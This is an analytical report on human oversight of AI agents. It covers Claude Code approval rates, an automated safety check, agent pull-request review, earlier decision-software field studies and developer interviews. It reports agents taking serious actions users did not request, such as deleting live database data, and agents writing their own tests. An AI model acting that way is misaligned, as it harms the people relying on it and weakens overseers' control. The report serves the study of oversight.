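Anthropic reported in August 2026 that Claude Code's users approve 97% of permission prompts. Its earlier article, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, gave 93%. Anthropic thinks many users approve by reflex, and its study in which testers approved most of the dangerous commands supports this. The high approval rate alone doesn't prove it, because a perfect reviewer would approve 99.5% of prompts if one in 200 concerned a dangerous action. OpenAI's automated reviewer for its coding agent, Codex, approved 99.1% of requests in a sample of the company's internal work.

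Users treat plans differently from permission prompts, rejecting 39% of the plans Claude Code presents for approval. This is partly because rejecting a plan is the normal way to revise it. According to *Permission modes*, Anthropic's user guide to these settings, users refuse a plan by choosing to keep planning and telling Claude what to change. People who ask for a plan have also usually decided to read it. Even so, a plan comes at a natural pause and describes what the agent intends to do, whereas a prompt shows a single command in the middle of a task. One of the options for approving a plan also changes the permission settings, stopping most of the prompts that would have followed.

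Many users have set Claude Code to ask for approval less often. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users, who run it by typing in a terminal, had written a rule that lets it run certain shell commands without asking. Shell commands are direct instructions to the computer, such as listing or deleting files. Some rules are narrow, but 5% allowed any command, and another 43% allowed programs that can themselves run almost anything. Anthropic does not make clear whether these are percentages of all command-line users or only of those with a rule, so the share of all command-line users who had in effect allowed everything is between about 24% and 48%.

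A quarter of interactive sessions started with approval prompts switched off. The 97% approval rate covers only the actions that still reached a person, so it is weak evidence of how closely people oversee agents overall. Many users made the important decision earlier, when they wrote a rule exempting actions from approval.

### Neglect or monitoring

People let agents do more without approval as they gain experience. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that users with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without any manual approval about 20% of the time. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted more often, in around 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. A turn is the work Claude does between a user's message and the next time it stops.

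This could be neglect, in which people get used to the agent and stop checking. Anthropic prefers the explanation that people move from approving each action (human in the loop) to watching and stepping in when something goes wrong (human on the loop). A new user who is asked to approve every action has little need to interrupt, since they can simply refuse.

The rise in interruptions is weaker evidence for monitoring than it looks, because experienced users may give the agent bigger jobs, with more actions per turn that could go wrong. Suppose a new user's turn has 10 actions and an experienced user's has 20. Interruptions would then fall slightly per action, from one in 200 to one in 222, even though they rose per turn. Anthropic notes that harder tasks could explain part of the increase.

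Many interruptions also have little to do with catching mistakes. In a sample of 500,000, users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%). Another 17% of interruptions came when Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7% came when users had enough help to continue alone. If experienced users have the same mix of reasons, they interrupt to correct or inform the agent in only about 3% of turns.

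The two trends may describe different people. Some experienced users might approve everything automatically without looking, while others keep approving by hand and interrupt often. People who reach 750 sessions may also have interrupted more from the start. Following the same users over time would help test these explanations, as would counting interruptions only in sessions without manual approval.

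A vendor with an automated check could test the two explanations more directly. It could run the check silently, without blocking anything, in sessions where the user has switched prompts off, and record when users interrupt. People who are monitoring should interrupt far more often when the check flags an action than when it does not, and soon enough to stop the action. People who have stopped looking would interrupt about equally often either way.

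An agent can also stop on its own to ask the user a question. Anthropic found that on complex tasks Claude Code asked for clarification more often than people interrupted it, and more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. In about a third of these stops it offered a choice between approaches, and in 11% it asked for approval before an action. An agent that asks at the right moments makes oversight easier, but the user then depends on it to notice what is doubtful.

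Independent data conflict with this finding. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions from open-source developers who had agreed to publish their logs. Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification in about 3% of turns, while users interrupted it in about 4.5%. These developers are early adopters who may work differently from other users. Their sessions are also more recent than those behind the earlier finding. Between the two, Anthropic's automated mode became available, and it may have changed the balance because it encourages Claude to keep working without asking clarifying questions.

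Users in these sessions exercised most of their control after the agent had finished a turn. They corrected it, rejected its work or reported a failure in about 46% of turns, roughly ten times as often as they interrupted it. They also left out about 30% of the code that agents wrote. These figures make it unlikely that users were simply neglecting to oversee the agents.

But users can object often and still miss serious faults. In 41% of sessions, the agent wrote more than 99% of the code the user saved to the project. Users objected about as often in these sessions as in others, yet an automated scanner found 0.47 new security flaws per 1,000 lines, compared with 0.12 where people wrote all the code themselves. The projects may have differed in other ways, and scanners raise false alarms. Still, code with a security flaw often appears to work, so the user has no obvious reason to object.

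### Which decisions people keep

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analyzes about 400,000 Claude Code sessions by about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. An AI model read each session, listed the meaningful decisions and attributed each one to the user or to Claude. On average, people made about 70% of the planning decisions (what to do, which approach to take and what counts as finished) and 20% of the execution decisions (such as which files to change and which commands to run).

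This division helps explain why users reject so many plans and so few prompts. Permission prompts concern execution, which most users have already left to the agent. A bookkeeper using such an agent to reconcile March's payments would decide what counts as a match but would probably have no opinion about which command the agent used to open the file.

However, the study counts decisions without accounting for how much each one matters. A user could make every planning decision in a session and still lose a database because of one command the agent chose.

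Users who knew more about the task delegated more work per instruction. The model rated each user's expertise from what they wrote, including how precisely they gave directions and what they asked Claude to verify. One message from a novice typically led to about five actions by Claude, and one from an expert to about 12. The rating measures knowledge of the task rather than of programming, so an accountant who has never used Python counts as an expert if they can state exactly which reconciliation rules a Python script must enforce and catch the case it gets wrong.

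Novices reached verified success in 15% of sessions, meaning that they achieved their goal and left firm evidence of it, such as passing tests. Users rated intermediate or higher did so in 28% to 33%. When a session ran into trouble, novices gave up without producing any code 19% of the time, compared with 5% to 7% for everyone else. Occupation mattered less. Among sessions that produced code, people in software jobs reached verified success 34% of the time and people in other jobs 29%.

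These comparisons allow for the type and estimated value of the work, but the ratings of expertise and success are not independent. The model judged both from the same transcript, and one sign of low expertise was that Claude tended to correct the user. A session that went badly for other reasons could therefore have made its user look like a novice. The result does agree with *Looks Fine to Me*, which also found that knowledge of the subject mattered more than experience with agents. Neither study tested whether people who know the subject are better at stopping a dangerous action.

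### A new default

The automated check that outperformed Anthropic's testers is a second AI model that blocks actions that look destructive, irreversible or outside what the user asked for. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* explains that users had to turn it on at launch. On August 14, 2026, it became the default for new sessions on the individual and team plans. By late November, it was the default on every plan for interactive sessions in the terminal and in VS Code, a popular code editor. Sessions still start with manual approval at organizations that use Anthropic's configuration for US health-privacy law.

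The check removes most of the decisions a person would otherwise make. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), a set of customer stories on Anthropic's website, reports that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions than under the old default. OpenAI reports that Codex stops for human approval about 200 times less often with an automated reviewer than with manual approval.

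| Decision | With manual approval | With Anthropic's automated check |
|---|---|---|
| Whether an action goes ahead | The user decides at a prompt, unless a standing permission covers it | Software decides in most cases |
| What counts as too risky | The user judges each case | Anthropic's rules apply, plus any that administrators or users add |
| Whether users can allow nearly all commands in advance | They can, unless an administrator forbids it | They cannot, because the check sets such broad permissions aside |

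OpenAI's figures show that whoever sets the boundary of Codex's restricted environment decides far more cases than the reviewer does. An action goes to the reviewer only if it would cross that boundary. The reviewer refused 0.9% of the actions it received, or 0.07% of all actions. This implies that about 8% of actions reached the reviewer and the other 92% went ahead because they stayed inside the boundary.

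Anthropic's new default automatically moved only the users who had kept the old default and were still answering prompts. People who had already chosen a different starting mode could keep it, though some were asked once about switching. Those who had turned prompts off could therefore continue with no check at all, unless an administrator stopped them.

The check is probably an improvement for someone who had been approving everything by reflex, but Anthropic concedes that it is arguably a step backward for someone who read each command carefully. In a test, an early version missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what its user authorized. Some of the engineers Vorwerck interviewed go back to manual approval for their most sensitive work.

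Anthropic supports the change with a comparison of real sessions from May and June 2026. Among sessions its safety systems flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automated check contained a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting data from a live database. But the comparison leaves out how often the systems flagged each kind of session. If they flagged one in 1,000 manual sessions and three in 1,000 automated ones, serious harm would be slightly more common with the automated check. Users also chose their own mode at the time, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

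The vendor's default applies only if the customer hasn't changed it. Anthropic's *Managed settings* describes how administrators can impose settings that individual users cannot override, with different policies for different groups. Administrators can turn off the automated check, or keep it but require a person's approval for particular actions, such as publishing code. They can also choose the mode in which sessions start and, according to Anthropic, prevent users from working without any prompts. Anthropic's configuration guide says developers may add their own exceptions, which can override some of the organization's softer rules but not its outright prohibitions.

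Garner Health, a healthcare technology company, used one such setting to make the automated check the default for all 550 of its employees. At the wholesaler, the IT administrator would control this setting. The finance manager could ask for a human checkpoint on new suppliers, but the administrator would have to enter it. Anthropic can also turn the automated check off from its servers, in which case sessions start with manual approval.

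### Who reviews and merges agent-written code

An agent's code often goes through another check after its user accepts it. On GitHub, the main website for sharing code, a change usually arrives as a pull request, a proposal that somebody must merge into the project before it takes effect. Much of this activity is public, so researchers can study it without a vendor's help. Several have used AIDev, a dataset that includes detailed records of 33,596 pull requests from five coding agents in popular projects.

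*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) found no recorded review for 61% of these agent-written pull requests. AI agents alone reviewed another 23%, and a person visibly took part in 16%. In projects with pull requests from both agents and people, human participation was almost identical for the two, though it took a different form, so the low overall figure is not evidence that people ignore code because an agent wrote it.

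| In the same projects | Written by agents | Written by people |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests in which a person visibly took part | 30% | 31% |
| Reviewed pull requests that only people reviewed | 8% | 25% |
| Human comments that give an agent an instruction | 26% | 2% |

A reviewer who tells an agent to fix a failed test is directing the work and may not have judged the code at all. The remaining human comments include remarks such as "thanks," which Duma and colleagues could not reliably separate from detailed criticism. But a person may also read a change carefully and merge it without commenting, and the record would show no review.

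Other definitions of review give very different results. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026) starts with 11,048 completed pull requests from the same dataset, removes those without human comments and treats the remaining 9,799, or 89%, as human-reviewed. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026) counts review conversations in 300 projects and finds that people started 88% of those about agent-written code. That count excludes pull requests that nobody discussed. If a company says people review most of its agents' code, the claim is therefore hard to interpret unless the company also says what it counts as a review.

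Decisions to merge are easier to count. Projects rejected 39% of the 11,048 completed pull requests, so somebody with authority over the code was often willing to refuse it. But the person who decides is frequently not independent. *Let's Make Every Pull Request Meaningful* (Yoshioka, Monno and colleagues, 2026) found that the same account submitted and merged the pull request in 77.5% of merged agent cases, compared with 57.6% of human ones.

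Yoshioka and colleagues warn that this may limit independent oversight. If the agent was working through its user's account, the person who commissioned the change also approved it. A project with one maintainer may have nobody else to approve changes. The figures do not distinguish such projects from companies that could have assigned a second person.

Merged agent code also needs fixing more often than human code. *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) followed 6,774 merged agent pull requests and found that the odds of a later fix were 1.62 times those for human work in the same projects. The agent that wrote the code also supplied 69.6% of the fixes. Before merging, the changes that would need fixing looked almost the same as the others, so reviewers had few clues about which to check more closely. The wholesaler would face the same difficulty in writing a rule to select suspicious payments.

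Reviewing an agent's code may also take more effort. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which human reviewers went through 11.8% more rounds for AI-generated code than for human-written code. The extra rounds could mean closer scrutiny or just more mistakes to correct.

### Beyond programmers and one vendor

Anthropic's findings may not hold for other companies' agents. SWE-chat is independent, but about 69% of its data also come from Claude Code. Anthropic has a commercial interest in fewer prompts, and it relies on its own AI model to classify most of what users did.

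Mistakes are also easier to fix in programming than in most work. A developer can often test code before release and restore an earlier version if something breaks, so monitoring an agent and correcting it may work well enough. Payments are much harder to reverse, so the same approach could be dangerous in a payments department.

Anthropic can partly see other work through the service that companies use to build their own agents on its models. Software still accounted for almost half of the actions there. A person seemed to be involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks and 67% on complex ones. Both figures are upper limits, because the model that classified the actions sometimes recorded human involvement where there was none. But companies may also have people check the results later, which Anthropic can't see.

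None of these records shows a user's position in an organization. The closest evidence comes from *Are We All Using Agents the Same Way?* (2026), which found that core developers left more comments on agents' pull requests than peripheral developers did (3.6 versus 2.0). But core developers are central contributors to a project and don't necessarily manage anyone. The logs record the same approval whether a team leader accepts a command because it is safe or a junior employee accepts it because the leader wants the release out by Friday. They also omit conversations where an employee asks for a stricter setting and the administrator refuses.

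A deployer could fill much of this gap itself by linking the agent's log to the staff directory. The wholesaler could then see whether the bookkeeper refuses invoices from the finance manager as often as comparable invoices from other people, and how many of those refusals the finance manager later reversed.

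## Field studies of earlier decision software: who gained and who lost control

A log linked to the staff directory would show whose refusals stand, but not why. Researchers who spent months in hospitals, police stations and courts could often see both. The software they studied makes predictions and a person takes any action, so it is not an agent. But organizations have used such tools for much longer than they have used agents, and these studies are the longest record of people overriding software at work.

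### Call workers and a faulty score

When someone in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, reports suspected child abuse or neglect, a call worker decides whether to send an investigator. In August 2016, the county introduced software that searches public records and gives most reports a score from 1 to 20. The score estimates the risk that a child will later enter foster care or be the subject of another report. The call worker was meant to make the decision, but if the foster-care score was 18 or more, the software labeled the investigation "mandatory," and the worker needed a supervisor's approval to skip it.

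A technical fault made the software display some wrong scores, though most were close to the right ones. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores and compared them with what workers had decided about 11,802 reports. When the displayed score was between 11 and 15, workers investigated almost 60% of the families whose score should have been higher, but only about 30% of the rest. These investigations were also more likely to find a problem. More than half led the county to offer the family services, compared with 15% for other families in the same score range. Workers did less well with scores that were too high, treating those families much like others with the same displayed score, except at the top of the scale.

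Workers investigated 66% of the families that the software labeled mandatory, and 57% of those it labeled mandatory by mistake, so supervisors must have approved many overrides. The figures can't show how many requests supervisors refused, or how often workers decided that asking wasn't worth the trouble. The score and the approval rule together still changed decisions. Before the software arrived, workers investigated 58% of the families that would have qualified for the label, and afterward 71%.

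De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest several reasons why the call workers kept control. The workers knew what the caller had said, and they had time to look up the original records, which were still correct when the software's inputs were wrong. They had also learned the job before the score existed. The study did not test these explanations separately. It also defines a mistake as a difference from the score the software should have displayed, so a mistaken score was not necessarily wrong about the child.

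The workers apparently corrected these cases without realizing that the software had a fault. They provided what Gaube and colleagues call real-time oversight, but nobody provided systemic oversight. A supervisor who had compared a few dozen overrides might have noticed that workers kept finding family histories that the score had missed.

The county has since expanded its use of defaults. According to *Summarizing Recent Research on Predictive Risk Models in Child Welfare* (2024), from the county's human services department, the software now defaults to an investigation for high-risk reports and to no investigation when the score is 12 or less and every child is at least seven years old. Intake supervisors can change either default and "do so regularly." They therefore have formal authority over these cases, and a call worker who disagrees with the default has to persuade a supervisor to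 change it.

A worker's willingness to disagree also depends on the employer. *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare* (Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues, 2022) identified four influences on how much the county's workers relied on the score, including what they knew about a family's circumstances and the pressure they felt from the organization. An agency can therefore discourage overrides without removing anyone's right to make them.

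### Whether the overrides helped

A score based on public records can disadvantage some groups, because poorer families appear in those records more often. *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"* (Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues, 2022) compared Allegheny's actual decisions with a hypothetical rule of investigating every family with a high score.

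| | Black children | White children | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investigated before the software arrived | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 |
| Investigated by workers who saw the score | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 |
| Investigated if the score alone decided | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 |

Stapleton and colleagues conclude that workers reduced the racial disparity in the software. But the gap was almost the same before the software arrived, so workers may only have stopped the score from widening it. The hypothetical rule would also have investigated more children of both races, which makes the gap in percentage points look larger. In relative terms, Black children would have been 36% more likely than white children to be investigated under the rule, compared with 16% more likely when workers decided.

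Interviews in GroupLens' *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022) suggest how workers reduced these disparities. One worker told the researchers that a prison sentence from ten years ago had nothing to do with a family's situation today.

The same data don't establish whether workers were more accurate than the score. In the researchers' first analysis, the score alone was right 4.5 percentage points more often. After the county supplied corrected data, the workers were right 2 points more often. Accuracy is also hard to define here, because an investigation can lead to a child's removal and so make a high score look correct.

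A randomized trial gives better evidence of what happens to children. In *Better Together*, Grimon and Mills (2025) studied 4,681 reports in a Colorado county where teams of about five social workers, led by at least one supervisor, met each weekday morning to decide which families to investigate. For randomly selected families, the team could consult a score much like Allegheny's and was free to ignore it. Teams consulted the score in at least 73% of these cases.

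Children in the group with the score had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries, although the teams investigated the same share of families overall and did not investigate more of the high-scoring ones. The teams' notes suggest that the score summarized a family's history and left them more time to discuss what it omitted, such as a recent change in the household. The benefits were concentrated in the more complex cases.

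Grimon and Mills estimate that the score alone would have done worse, and that requiring teams to investigate every high-scoring family would not have helped. They had to rely on estimates because the county could not legally let software decide alone. The tool's developer also helps lead the research program that the trial is part of. Even so, the trial is the strongest evidence that people with full discretion can improve on a score.

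The teams may have helped because their members did different things. One person would look up a data source while another wrote down the main points. In Cymek's experiments, by contrast, both members of a pair monitored the same process, and each relaxed because the other was watching.

### Radiologists who questioned the software and radiologists who ignored it

Doctors have more professional standing than call workers, and a hospital can rarely make them accept a machine's diagnosis. Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina (2022), in *To Engage or Not to Engage with AI for Critical Judgments*, spent ten months observing 40 radiologists in three departments of a large US teaching hospital and recorded more than 1,000 diagnoses. In every department, the radiologists formed their own opinion before looking at the software's answer, and they had the final say. The software's answers often differed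 from theirs and came without explanations.

Only the lung cancer specialists regularly investigated these disagreements. When the software marked a spot they had passed over, they zoomed in, changed the contrast, scrolled through neighboring layers of the scan and looked up earlier scans. One of them examined three such spots, accepted two and rejected the third. Another found that the software was down, messaged and phoned a technician, and reluctantly finished without it.

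The breast cancer specialists usually dismissed the software's marks after a brief look. They saw more than 100 patients a day, spent less than three minutes on each, and knew from years of experience that most of the marks were harmless. The radiologists who assessed the maturity of children's bones worked from a single X-ray of the hand. When the software disagreed with them, they could only recheck the same X-ray and the same textbook, so they rarely learned anything that would change their minds. The software also gave ages in years and months, while the radiologists worked in whole years and could not tell where the extra precision came from.

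Lebovitz and colleagues suggest that three things explain the differences between the departments: whether the software reduced the doctors' uncertainty, how much time they had, and how much other evidence they could examine. The study covered only three departments, so it can't separate the effects of these factors. The researchers also had no long-term records of the patients' health, so the breast specialists may have been right to ignore most of what the software marked.

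The study goes too far when it describes unquestioning use as essentially automation. The description fits a doctor who accepts every answer without thinking, but the breast and bone specialists mostly ignored the software. A doctor who ignores it keeps all the authority, and the hospital has bought a tool that changes few diagnoses.

The radiologists' ability to question the bone software also depended on someone else. The method behind the software can produce a map of which parts of an X-ray most affected its answer, but the hospital's version did not include one. One radiologist had wondered aloud whether the software was looking at the wrist, and she could have used such a map to check.

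### The people between the software and the manager

When the Dutch police built a system to predict crime, control passed to staff who were only supposed to relay its predictions. The system predicted, a week ahead, where and when crimes such as burglary were likely. Local police managers were meant to use the predictions to decide where to send officers, but they found the system too complex to use themselves. The job of explaining its output therefore fell to intelligence officers, a low-status group who had mostly searched databases for their colleagues.

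Waardenburg, Huysman and Sergeeva (2022), in *In the Land of the Blind, the One-Eyed Man Is King*, followed these intelligence officers for 31 months. At first, the officers copied every prediction into a long weekly list, which the managers mostly ignored. They then tried to find out why the system made each prediction. The data scientists who had built it could list the variables but not say which ones mattered in a particular case. When an intelligence officer reported that the system was predicting car break-ins where cars were not allowed, a data scientist replied that the place really was a parking area.

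The intelligence officers had more success learning what the managers wanted, which was "as little as possible." They cut the weekly list from about 28 time slots to five and from about 56 locations to two. They deleted predictions that made no sense to them and added details from police files. Eventually they asked the local IT desk for a spreadsheet tool that sorted past crimes in a way they could understand. They then used the official system mainly to double-check their conclusions. They presented their advice on a single slide. The managers usually followed it and did not know that it no longer came from the algorithm. The head of the intelligence department preferred not to bother them with such choices.

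This is close to Aghion and Tirole's model, in which a boss without information approves what an informed subordinate proposes. Unexpectedly, the informed party here was the staff who worked between the managers and the software. They understood the managers' needs and had access to the files, and they had real authority over where officers went, rather than the managers or the software. As in the organizations Crozier studied, people of low rank gained power by handling something that nobody else could.

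An outside survey would have missed this, because the managers attended the meetings and made the decisions and so would have counted as the humans in the loop. The managers also gave the algorithm much of the credit for a 47% fall in burglaries in one year, although by then the intelligence officers were removing most of its predictions. Burglaries may have fallen for other reasons, and nobody tested whether the intelligence officers' choices were better than the system's.

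### Courts and newsrooms

Staff with more standing also quietly depart from official practice. *Algorithms in Practice*, by the sociologist Angèle Christin (2017), compared criminal courts with online newsrooms. In both, she found a gap between what algorithms were meant to do and how people used them, which she analyzes as decoupling. Journalists and legal professionals limited the software's effect by dragging their feet, gaming it or criticizing it openly.

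Any of these tactics can be absent from a record of overrides. For example, if a court employee adjusts an uncertain entry until the score matches the decision they already favor, the log will show that the employee agreed with the software.

### When overrides add error or bias

Judges are about as free as anyone to reject a risk score. Some US courts adopted these scores hoping to jail fewer people before trial. A research review by De-Arteaga and colleagues reports that jail numbers fell by less than expected or not at all, largely because judges varied so much in how closely they followed the scores. In Kentucky, the gap between Black and white defendants grew. Judges in whiter counties followed the recommendations more closely, and judges overrode low and moderate risk scores more often when the defendant was Black.

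The economists Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac studied felony sentencing in Virginia in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (2024). Judges gave longer sentences to defendants with higher risk scores and shorter ones to those with lower scores, but there was no robust evidence that reoffending fell. This was partly because judges were lenient with young defendants, who have a high risk of reoffending. Their leniency made the score less useful for preventing crime, but it wasn't necessarily a mistake, since a judge may reasonably think that a 19-year-old deserves less blame.

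People may also catch mistakes in only one direction. In Maryland, according to De-Arteaga and colleagues, clerical errors sometimes made the recommended sentence too long or too short. Judges tended to discount recommendations that were too harsh, but were more likely to follow ones that were too lenient for violent offenses. Allegheny's call workers, by contrast, were better at spotting scores that understated the risk. At the wholesaler, a bookkeeper who worries about fraud might reliably catch overpayments but never notice that the agent underpays a small supplier every month.

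Overrides can also remove a safeguard. The Dutch data scientists had left information about individuals out of their system to prevent profiling. The managers then asked the intelligence officers for names, and the officers began adding possible suspects who had been active in the area. They acted in good faith and had more information than the software, but they brought back the risk of profiling.

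Giving discretion to more people also makes decisions less consistent. *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* (2022) found that Allegheny's senior call screeners persistently investigated a larger share of reports than junior ones did. If the two groups receive similar reports, a family's chance of an investigation depends partly on who handles the call.

These findings are compatible with the Colorado trial, where teams had information that the score lacked and had to discuss it with colleagues before deciding. A judge also has information that a score lacks, but usually decides alone. An organization that lets people override its software therefore has to check the overrides as well as the software. The Dutch managers could not do this because they didn't know overrides were happening.

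### Which conditions carry over to agents

A person can ignore a prediction tool and stay in control. The breast specialists dismissed most of the software's marks, and their own diagnoses stood. But someone who ignores an agent that acts first loses control. If the wholesaler's bookkeeper does not check the agent on Tuesday, it still pays that day's invoices. So some of the conditions that kept front-line staff in control of earlier software do not work for agents.

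Independent information still helps if the firm protects it. Allegheny's workers could correct a bad score because the software had not changed the underlying records. An invoice agent, however, writes to the accounts it reads, so a payment will match the agent's own entry even when both are wrong. The bookkeeper needs the supplier's original invoice and bank details confirmed by telephone, and the agent must not be able to edit either.

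The overseer's time to think is harder to preserve. Nobody acted on a report of child neglect until a worker or a team had decided what to do. An agent sends a payment below $5,000 without waiting for anyone's decision unless its permission settings require a delay. The finance manager could tell the agent to hold any payment to a changed bank account for a day, which would give the bookkeeper roughly the time to think that the Colorado teams had each morning. That time then depends on whoever writes the settings. If an action can't be delayed or undone, a human decision about it is useful only when made beforehand.

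A radiologist can disregard software because the hospital needs the radiologist's diagnosis, but the wholesaler's agent can make a $4,000 payment without the bookkeeper's signature. Professional standing therefore matters most earlier, when the firm decides what the agent may do alone, and a bookkeeper is less likely than a senior doctor to take part in that decision.

A supportive supervisor matters more with an agent than with a score. A call worker in Allegheny asked the supervisor to approve a decision before anyone acted on it. A bookkeeper who objects after an agent has acted is asking the finance manager to accept that the firm made a mistake, contact the bank and perhaps upset a supplier. The firm could make objecting easier by reversing Allegheny's rule, so that the bookkeeper could freeze the agent's payments at any time and restarting them would require the finance manager's approval.

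Intermediaries would work differently too. The Dutch intelligence officers could replace a prediction because they had up to a week before anyone acted on it. A person between a manager and an agent doesn't have that time, so their influence comes from the rules they write beforehand and the reports they write afterward. If the bookkeeper reduces the agent's 1,000 weekly payments to one slide for the finance manager, the bookkeeper decides which problems the manager hears about, much as the intelligence officers did. The manager could guard against this by opening five random payments each week, including some that the slide doesn't mention.

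## Interviews and observation of people who work with agents

Researchers have begun to interview and observe people who use AI agents at work, much as others did with radiologists and police officers. Interviews can reveal what logs don't record, such as why a developer reads one change line by line but accepts the next without reading it as closely. But interviews depend on what people remember and are willing to admit, and they rarely show whether the checking worked.

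### How experienced developers oversee coding agents

*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) reports interviews with 17 developers, conducted in July and August 2025. Twelve used agents every day, and 13 had at least seven years of programming experience. Twelve of the 17 worked at Microsoft, the researchers' employer, partly because confidentiality agreements made developers elsewhere reluctant to talk. The researchers chose heavy users at well-funded firms because they reasoned that anything these developers found difficult would probably be worse for others.

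The developers described four forms of oversight:

- Control set beforehand: the developer gives the agent limits and standing instructions before assigning a task, such as a list of things it must never delete.
- Joint planning: the developer and the agent draft and revise a plan, or split a large task into pieces that the developer can test separately.
- Live monitoring: the developer watches the agent work and steps in if needed.
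- Later review: the developer reads, tests and corrects the result.

This list partly reflects the interview questions, which asked what developers did before, during and after a run, as Dhanorkar and colleagues acknowledge.

Several developers put a lot of effort into planning. One had learned from bad experience not to leave an agent alone with a whole project, because it would make an important technical decision, forget it, and make a different one hours later. Another wrote the few crucial lines of code himself when the agent kept misunderstanding what was needed. But developers could not always tell in advance how much detail an agent needed, and explaining a task could take more effort than the agent saved.

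Developers rarely monitored agents as they ran. Most never made a point of reading the agent's reasoning, and those who did only glanced at it. Dhanorkar and colleagues suggest this was because the tasks were small. On software that customers relied on, a run typically took between a few dozen seconds and a minute. One developer also found that correcting an agent halfway through did not get it back on track, so he had to stop it, rewrite the prompt and start again.

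The usage records leave open whether experienced users who interrupt their agents often are really monitoring them. The developers in these interviews noticed trouble from indirect signs, such as a run taking unusually long, so people can interrupt an agent without having watched it. But the interviews are old for this technology, and agents now often work for much longer between stops. Skipping live monitoring is riskier when a run lasts an hour, though watching for an hour is also much harder.

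How closely developers checked code depended on what it was for. One read and approved every line of code that would become part of a larger system, because colleagues made decisions in meetings that relied on him knowing exactly how it worked. Another was happy to let the agent "run wild" on a prototype she needed only for a demonstration, so a lack of objections in her log would not be evidence of neglect. The first developer knew colleagues would question him about the code, which fits Cymek's finding that people check more carefully when they expect someone to evaluate their own work.

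### Four shortcuts in reviewing an agent's work

Developers discussed later review more than any other form of oversight, and they found it tiring. One compared reading an agent's code to reading someone else's handwriting. Whenever the agent fixed a fault, it might also change something elsewhere, so the developer had to review the code again. Dhanorkar and colleagues identify four shortcuts developers used to cope. The right-hand columns of the table apply these shortcuts to the imaginary wholesaler.

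| Shortcut | What developers did | The same habit at the wholesaler | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treating the plan as a record of what the agent did | Checked the plan and ignored the steps in between | The clerk approves the weekly list of payments due and never compares it with the payments made | A payment that was not on the list |
| Treating passed tests as proof | Read the test results instead of the code | The bookkeeper checks that each payment equals the invoice total | The right amount sent to a fraudster's account |
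| Skimming for signs of trouble | Glanced over summaries and the names of functions | The bookkeeper scrolls through the suppliers' names | One changed digit in an account number |
| Trusting the agent on unfamiliar matters | Accepted its use of a software library they did not know | The bookkeeper accepts its tax treatment of a foreign invoice | The wrong tax rate |

The first shortcut may help explain why Claude Code's users reject so many plans and so few permission prompts. A developer who has worked hard on a plan may feel that the important decisions are settled. One developer said he looked at the plan and the result and did not care what the agent did in between, though a plan describes only the intended steps.

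Test results are better evidence, provided the tests are good. One developer suggested that people could take full responsibility for the tests and stop reading the code. Whoever wrote the tests would then have real authority over what the software did. This would not work if the agent also wrote the tests, as it did for some developers, because the agent can put the same misunderstanding of a requirement into both the code and the test. Tests that people write can also be inadequate, as the silent defects in *Looks Fine to Me* showed.

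Trusting the agent on unfamiliar matters is the most worrying of the four, because reviewers then check least in the areas they know least about. One developer released a feature written in Go, a programming language he had not known a month earlier. He reviewed every line and thought they "looked legit," but admitted that he was no judge of Go. An auditor would still find a complete review by an experienced engineer. Another developer gave two agents the same prompt and felt more confident when they agreed. That is reasonable only if the agents don't tend to make the same mistakes.

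The researchers at first disagreed about these habits. One saw them as risky shortcuts and another as a way of coping. After looking again at why developers used them, the researchers eventually described the habits as imperfect but necessary. Their account explains the developers' motives, but nobody counted the faults that got through, so the study can't show whether the shortcuts are safe. With 17 participants, it also can't show how common each habit is.

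### An agent that another team had configured

One participant, a developer with at least seven years' experience who used agents daily, had not set up the agent his team assigned tasks to. His team had to ask another team to connect it, and he believed the other team had also chosen the underlying AI model. He said his own team "just sort of get the end-user impact."

The developer could still review the agent's code and stop or restart a run. But the other team's choices affected how many mistakes he would have to find. If that team switched to a cheaper, more error-prone model, he might notice more faulty code without knowing why. The wholesaler's bookkeeper is in a similar position but would need training to configure an agent. The developer probably could have configured one already, but he lacked control because of how his company had divided the work.

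Other developers had controls they barely used. One used the default mode and had not experimented with the configuration. Several felt they had little influence over how their agents worked. Dhanorkar and colleagues attribute this partly to the developers' reliance on one-off prompts instead of standing instructions. A developer who did maintain such instructions called them his most important asset. Anyone who can edit a shared instruction file can affect the work of every colleague whose agent reads it, perhaps without those colleagues noticing.

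The researchers' interview guide covered how developers chose, configured and checked agents, but not managers, deadlines or who could overrule whom. We therefore don't know whether the other team would have agreed if this developer had asked for a different model or tighter limits.

### Checking agents in a biology laboratory

The people Passi and Singh studied had much more time to check agents, because checking them was their research. Passi and Singh did their fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory, where biologists and computer scientists gave agents small research tasks and compared how well different systems performed. The researchers examined the results and logs afterward rather than watching the agents continuously.

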